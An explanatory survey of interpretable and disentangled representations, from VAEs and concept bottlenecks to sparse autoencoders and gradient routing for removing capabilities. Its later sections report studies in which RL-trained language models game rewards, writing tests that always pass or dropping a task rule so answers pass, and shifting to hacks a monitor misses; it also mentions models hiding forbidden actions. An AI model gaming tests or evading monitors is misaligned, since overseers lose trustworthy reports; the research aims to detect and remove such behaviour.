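Even a VAE with fully readable factors describes its data and does not explain another model's decisions. Suppose a separate network, trained on pixels, decides whether portraits are acceptable for passports, and it usually rejects dark ones. A VAE trained on the same portraits has a clean variable for lighting, but the network might be responding either to the lighting or to shadows on the wall behind the person. *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023) uses a VAE's factors to find features of a data set that a classifier could exploit. This helps identify risks in the data, but finding out whether a particular classifier exploits those features requires testing it.

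One could instead translate the network's internal code into human concepts after training. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* points out that the translation may match the person's concepts without matching what the network computes. Learning a lossless translation can also take many labels. With ten yes-or-no concepts, it may take up to 1,024 annotated examples if the network's code is not aligned with the concepts, compared with roughly ten if it is.

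The strongest argument for factorised models is that they avoid this translation. If a linear classifier uses only the labelled code, the calculation itself explains the decision. For example, a portrait might have a brightness of 0.5, with a weight of 2, and a head turn of 0.4, with a weight of −3. These contribute 1.0 and −1.2, so the score is −0.2 and the portrait fails. Reducing the head turn to 0.1 would raise the score to 0.7, and the portrait would pass. Nobody has to estimate which features mattered, and anyone who disagrees with a value can change it and see the new decision.

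Training with concept labels also produces concepts that ordinary training may not. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read bird attributes from a standard network, the probes were wrong 9.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. Joint training slightly reduced task accuracy on birds, and there was no loss on the knee x-rays.

A generative model has further advantages over a plain bottleneck. Its decoder lets a user see how a concept changes the image, and its residual code can hold unlabelled variation without passing it to the classifier. The model can learn from unlabelled images, and Marconato and colleagues note that it can also use pairs or groups, which plain bottlenecks can't.

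Leakage is the main objection to this case, but independent training partly avoids it. The classifier is trained only on true concept values, so it cannot learn a threshold at 0.85. This raised the error only from 0.418 to 0.435 on the knee x-rays, but from 19.9% to 24.0% on the birds.

The problem is harder when the concept list leaves out something the decision needs. Hybrid models also give the classifier some unlabelled variables, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing this side channel can substantially reduce accuracy. But with the side channel, correcting a concept no longer controls the decision, because the classifier may have the same information from the unlabelled variables. The designer of a partially labelled model faces the same tradeoff when deciding whether to give the classifier the residual code. Doing so lets the classifier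 use information the annotators left out, but the labels then explain its decisions only in part.

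## 2020–2026: Labelled factors in larger image and language models

Most of the models described so far generate small, often slightly blurred images. Since 2020, researchers have applied the same idea to larger image generators and to language models. Labels fix the meaning of one part of the model, and the rest captures what the labels leave out. In some of the newest versions, the labels determine which part of the network each training example may change, rather than setting the value of a variable.

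### StyleGAN with a few labels

StyleGAN is a GAN that can generate faces at 1024 × 1024 pixels. A mapping network turns random noise z into a set of "styles", which adjust every layer of the network that generates the image. Styles in the early, low-resolution layers affect coarse features such as pose, and styles in the later layers affect fine ones such as colour.

Nie, Karras and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-Supervised StyleGAN for Disentanglement Learning*, gave the mapping network a second input with one number per factor. As in InfoGAN, an encoder has to recover these numbers from the generated image. Even without labels, this worked better than the VAEs they tried. On rendered kitchen scenes from Isaac3D, reduced to 128 × 128 pixels, the average MIG was 0.33, compared with at most 0.25 for β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE. The difference in image quality was much larger. The Fréchet inception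 distance, which is lower when generated images resemble real ones as a group, was 2.2 for the new model and 122.6 for the best VAE.

The labels enter through the encoder. For a real image x with known factor values c, training adds the loss

L_sup = ‖E(x) − c‖

which doesn't update the generator directly. The generator learns what c means from the encoder. It has to draw images from which the encoder can recover c, and the labelled images have taught the encoder that the first number is, say, the brightness of the lamp.

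The encoder also learns from blends of labelled and generated images. If a labelled image has a lamp value of 0.25 and a generated one has 0.75, a blend with 80% of the first and 20% of the second gets the value 0.35. Because the generator can produce any number of images to blend, a few labelled images yield many training examples. When Nie and colleagues left out the blends, the average scores fell on both data sets they measured.

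Those data sets were Isaac3D and Falcor3D, which contains rendered living rooms. Both have images of 512 × 512 pixels. With labels on 0.25% of Isaac3D (about 1,800 images) or 2.5% of Falcor3D (about 5,800 images), the model performed nearly as well as it did when trained with every label. Each labelled image had labels for all the factors.

Nie and colleagues scored the encoder and the generator separately. For the generator, they trained another encoder on all the labels and used it to measure the factors in generated images. A MIG computed from these measurements shows how cleanly each number in c controls its own factor. The table gives the results with labels on 0.1% of Isaac3D and 0.5% of Falcor3D.

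| Training | Isaac3D, encoder | Isaac3D, generator | Falcor3D, encoder | Falcor3D, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Encoder also learns to recover c from generated images | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Generator not trained to make c recoverable | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.03 |

In the last row, the encoder still recognises the factors well, but they have almost no effect on the generator's output, as in the Yale B model that predicted the lighting but could not relight a face. Nie and colleagues infer a trade-off between recognising the factors and using them in generation from the middle row. The evidence is weak, because the encoder's gain on Isaac3D is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.12, and on Falcor3D both scores fell.

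They also trained the model on CelebA at 256 × 256 pixels, with all 40 attributes labelled on about 1,000 photographs (0.5%). They judged these results only by looking at latent traversals, which changed one attribute smoothly and seemed to leave the others unchanged.

The noise z has to supply everything the attributes omit, such as the person's identity and the background. A VAE's encoder can copy a labelled factor into the residual code, but a GAN draws z and c independently, so z can't contain the value of c. However, z can still change the effect of c. The same smile value could widen the mouth in one face and lift the cheeks in another, and a few traversals might not reveal this. Nie and colleagues left to future work the case in which labels cover only some of the factors.

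They also built a version for editing photographs of scenes unlike those in training. It replaces the generator's low-resolution layers with a shrunken copy of the photograph, for example at 64 × 64 pixels, and uses c only for fine details. With 1% of Isaac3D labelled, it could edit kitchen images in which the robot arm stood in a new position and held an object of an unfamiliar shape. The shrunken photograph acts as the residual code and shows any factor visible at that size, so the method can edit only details that the small copy loses.

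### Concept bottlenecks inside a generator

A concept bottleneck classifier can decide from a short list of named concepts, but a generative model needs more information than "smiling" and "glasses" to draw a face. Ismail and colleagues (2024) therefore gave their concept bottleneck generative model two channels. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains that labels train one channel to represent known concepts, while the other, unlabelled channel represents the remaining information. Both channels use embeddings, which are lists of numbers, and an additional loss encourages the unlabelled embeddings to be orthogonal (perpendicular) to the labelled ones.

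Perpendicular embeddings can still carry the same information. Suppose the labelled embedding is (1, 0) for smiling faces and (−1, 0) for all others, while the unlabelled embedding is (0, 1) for smiling faces and (0, −1) for all others. The two are perpendicular for every face, so the additional loss does not penalise them, yet the unlabelled embedding alone is enough to tell whether a face is smiling. The decoder could then take the smile from the unlabelled embedding and ignore the labelled one. Mahinpei and colleagues found the same weakness in uncorrelated variables.

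*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) builds a similar division into a language model that generates proteins. The concepts describe the whole protein, but the model generates it one token at a time. The paper argues that the embeddings need an unlabelled part because the space of possible outputs is too large for known concepts alone. It also points out that models trained on images and text now make photographs easy to label, but that no good equivalent exists for proteins.

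*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a bottleneck to an already trained generator, whereas building one in from the start requires training a new generator. The method splits the generator at an intermediate layer and inserts an autoencoder, which converts the layer's output into concept scores and back. Each concept gets one score per possible value, so a yes-or-no concept has two, such as "smiling" and "not smiling". Changing the scores edits the image. The paper also proposes editing by optimisation and a component that takes even less compute and only controls the concepts.

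As in M1, the labels enter only after the generative model is trained. If the model's layer mixes smiling with age, the inserted autoencoder has to separate them, or changing the smile will also change the age. The autoencoder also has to preserve the hair, the background and everything else the scores don't cover, and any path that preserves these could also carry information about the smile.

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same order of training for a classifier. It first trains a StyleGAN and then predicts the concepts from the StyleGAN's latent codes, on the grounds that a generator has to keep rare and subtle details that an ordinary image classifier may discard. This helps with unusual concepts, but with a richer code, soft concept predictions can also leak more unrelated information.

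Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step. Flow matching is a closely related method. The flow-matching model mentioned earlier made learning from 100 labels slightly easier on Shapes3D, but it learned its code without labels, so someone still has to work out which part of the code represents which factor.

### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

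A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of internal numbers, called activations, and a single number may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to separate these things without labels. An SAE's encoder converts the activations into a much longer list of latent variables, most of which are zero for any one piece of text, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from this list. The limit on how many variables can be active at once replaces the short code that forces a VAE to compress. Researchers call each variable a feature, and find out what it means afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

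In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the same features each time it is trained. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same text in the same order for both and changed only the random seed.

They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, choosing the pairs to maximise overall cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights both gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

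Paulo and Belrose compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from separate training runs and found that only 42% of the features were shared. For a larger SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Most of the features missing from a second run were also missing from further runs. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

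A feature can be easy to interpret without being identifiable. One of the unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test of how well it predicted when the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of only 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

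The overlap fell when the SAE had more features in total or more active at once, and rose with longer training. An older design, which penalises the size of the activations instead of keeping a fixed number of them, gave more consistent results. Earlier studies of small SAEs of this type on GPT-2 reported that over 90% of the features were shared. Still, Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

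The result looks less damaging in light of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). The paper estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, across several language models and SAE designs. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing the activations and preserving the model's predictions. Most of the unstable features responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text, and each had little effect on its own.

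In an artificial example with known features, the SAEs recovered the space spanned by a group of features but divided it differently in each run. This is like recovering handwriting style as a whole without separating slant from thickness. A loss like that of Locatello and colleagues could require a particular SAE feature to follow a labelled concept, but it would do little to stabilise tens of thousands of unlabelled features.

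### Labels that decide where a network learns

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) uses labels to control where a network stores what it learns. Ordinary training adjusts all of a network's weights after every example. Gradient routing blocks some of the gradients, so a labelled example can change only a chosen part of the network. The method does not change how the network calculates its output.

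They demonstrated this with an autoencoder that compresses MNIST digits into 32 numbers. The aim was to store the digits 0 to 4 in the top 16 and the digits 5 to 9 in the bottom 16. For an image of a 3, training goes as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 32 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from them.
2. The reconstruction error produces gradients for all 32 numbers. The procedure keeps the gradients for the top half and sets those for the bottom half to zero.
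3. The encoder learns from the remaining gradients, so it gets no encouragement to describe the 3 in the bottom half.
4. A penalty on the absolute size of the code still applies to both halves. For a 3, it pushes the bottom half toward zero, and the reconstruction error no longer pushes back.

A second penalty discourages correlation between the halves. To check the result, Cloud and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the bottom half alone, without letting it affect the encoder. This decoder works like a probe, except that it rebuilds the whole image. The table gives its average error per pixel.

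| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Routing without penalties | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Routing without penalties, one main decoder per group of digits | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Penalties without routing | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Only 5–9 routed, with a stronger penalty on the bottom half | 0.23 | 0.13 |

With routing and penalties, the probe rebuilt the digits 5 to 9 well but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Neither routing nor the penalties achieved this alone. Digits share strokes and curves, and Cloud and colleagues found that an ordinary autoencoder trained only on 5 to 9 could also encode 0 to 4. The penalties are needed to remove this ability from the bottom half.

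In the last row, the labels restrict only one group. Digits 5 to 9 can change only the bottom half, while digits 0 to 4 can change both halves. The two groups still separated, though less cleanly. Cloud and colleagues say the visible difference was usually smaller outside their chosen settings, and they describe the separation of digits as "unnatural".

M2's label specifies which digit the decoder should draw, whereas a routing label specifies only which half of the encoding should store an image. Nothing in the training makes the 16 numbers in either half interpretable. We know that the bottom half represents the digits 5 to 9, but not which number represents slant, or even which distinguishes a 5 from a 6.

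Routing can also tie a concept to a single internal dimension of a model. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million parameters on web text. Whenever the next word was "California", they let the gradients in the middle layers pass through only one dimension. After training, adding a constant to that dimension made the model write about California. The dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although none of these words had been routed. This spread is useful when labels are incomplete, but it counts as leakage if the variable is meant to represent California alone.

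### When some examples have no label

Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related examples "absorption". Once training on labelled examples has built a useful feature in the chosen part of the network, the model can also use it for similar unlabelled examples. This reduces the error on those examples, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption only works if the model can use the chosen part on unlabelled examples.

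They tested absorption with a small language model trained on children's stories. They wanted a model that couldn't continue stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of the collection. They added neurons to the model, routed typical words from the labelled forest stories to them, and deleted these neurons after training. The usual alternative is data filtering, which means removing the labelled stories and training on the rest.

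When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most robust to later attempts to retrain the ability. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. A design with a separate component for labelled forest stories failed unless all the labels were present, because unlabelled forest stories bypassed that component and trained the rest of the network. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of routed text.

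In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the method and measured the leakage. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on English and Spanish stories and reserved a few of its parameters for Spanish. Labelled Spanish text could change only the reserved parameters, while unlabelled text could change all the parameters. They also switched the reserved parameters off for some of the English text so that the model would work without them.

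With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could have changed any parameter. After Shilov and colleagues deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. By their definition, the leakage was therefore about 0.7%. It stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and was lower in larger models across the tested range of 8 to 64 million parameters. They also examined the gradients and found that Spanish text mainly changed the reserved parameters even when its updates were not restricted to them.

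Two languages are unusually easy to separate because they share few words, so Shilov and colleagues also trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They labelled whole articles, so articles on medicine or chemistry could contain unlabelled biology. At any level of general knowledge, their method left less knowledge of biology than filtering did, but it slowed general learning by the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the computation. The model took 350 steps of further training to relearn biology, the same as after strict filtering. After a standard method that removes knowledge from a finished model, relearning took 50 steps.

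*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several subjects and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Each subject, such as virology or nuclear physics, has its own small module, which the operator can switch on or off for different users. One model can thus replace several trained on differently filtered data. Roland and colleagues report that when labels were incomplete, switching off a module removed abilities in its subject far better than filtering the data did.

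Removing a module doesn't necessarily remove all of a model's ability to predict text on that module's subject. In an experiment on children's stories, Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines. The model still predicted these stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training. A model that had never seen such stories did as well as an ordinary model at 65%, so most of this ability must come from what all the stories have in common.

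### Labels with a systematic blind spot

The Spanish experiment left examples unlabelled at random. A real labelling system is more likely to miss the same kind of example every time. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in language models that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Such models sometimes earn the reward without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

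In one task, the model had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target number, along with a program to test it. The model earned the reward if the expression passed that test. The simplest hack was to write a test that always passes. A subtler one was to remove the rule that each number may be used only once. The automatic monitor detected every case of the simplest hack but no cases of any other.

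When Ward and colleagues subtracted reward for detected hacks, Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, stopped using the simple hack. Instead, it removed the rule in about 26% of its answers, and the monitor missed all of these. With routing, the monitor's output didn't affect the reward. Training on flagged answers could change only a small set of added neurons, which Ward and colleagues deleted after training. Before the deletion, the model used the simple hack in up to 38% of its answers. Afterwards, it hardly hacked. In a version of the task where hacking was impossible, the share of problems it solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

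This isn't strong evidence of absorption, because the undetected hacks never emerged during the routed training. The model could keep using the simple hack without losing reward, so training didn't favor switching to another. Six artificial tasks with a much smaller model provide a better test. In these, detecting some forms of a hack suppressed the undetected forms too.

The method relies on additional training as well as the monitor's labels. Ward and colleagues simultaneously trained the model on a related task that offered no hacks, with the removable neurons switched off, so that it learned to work without them. For each of the six artificial tasks, they used the task itself for this additional training and penalised the hacks that the monitor detected.

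### Partial explanations in current practice

Cloud and colleagues present gradient routing as an alternative to understanding a whole network. They argue that controlling the few mechanisms that matter for safety might be enough. A routed module fits this aim because an operator can remove it, or check when it is active, without knowing how it works.

The largest interpretability teams have since moved in a similar direction, though not specifically toward routing. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could improve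 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A model's text may therefore reveal less about what it is doing, which makes it more urgent to inspect its activations directly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

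Gradient routing is suited to dangers developers can name before training, such as virology or a known hack. Lindsey also describes investigations of past behaviour, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators then need to find out what the model was responding to, which may have no label or reserved module.
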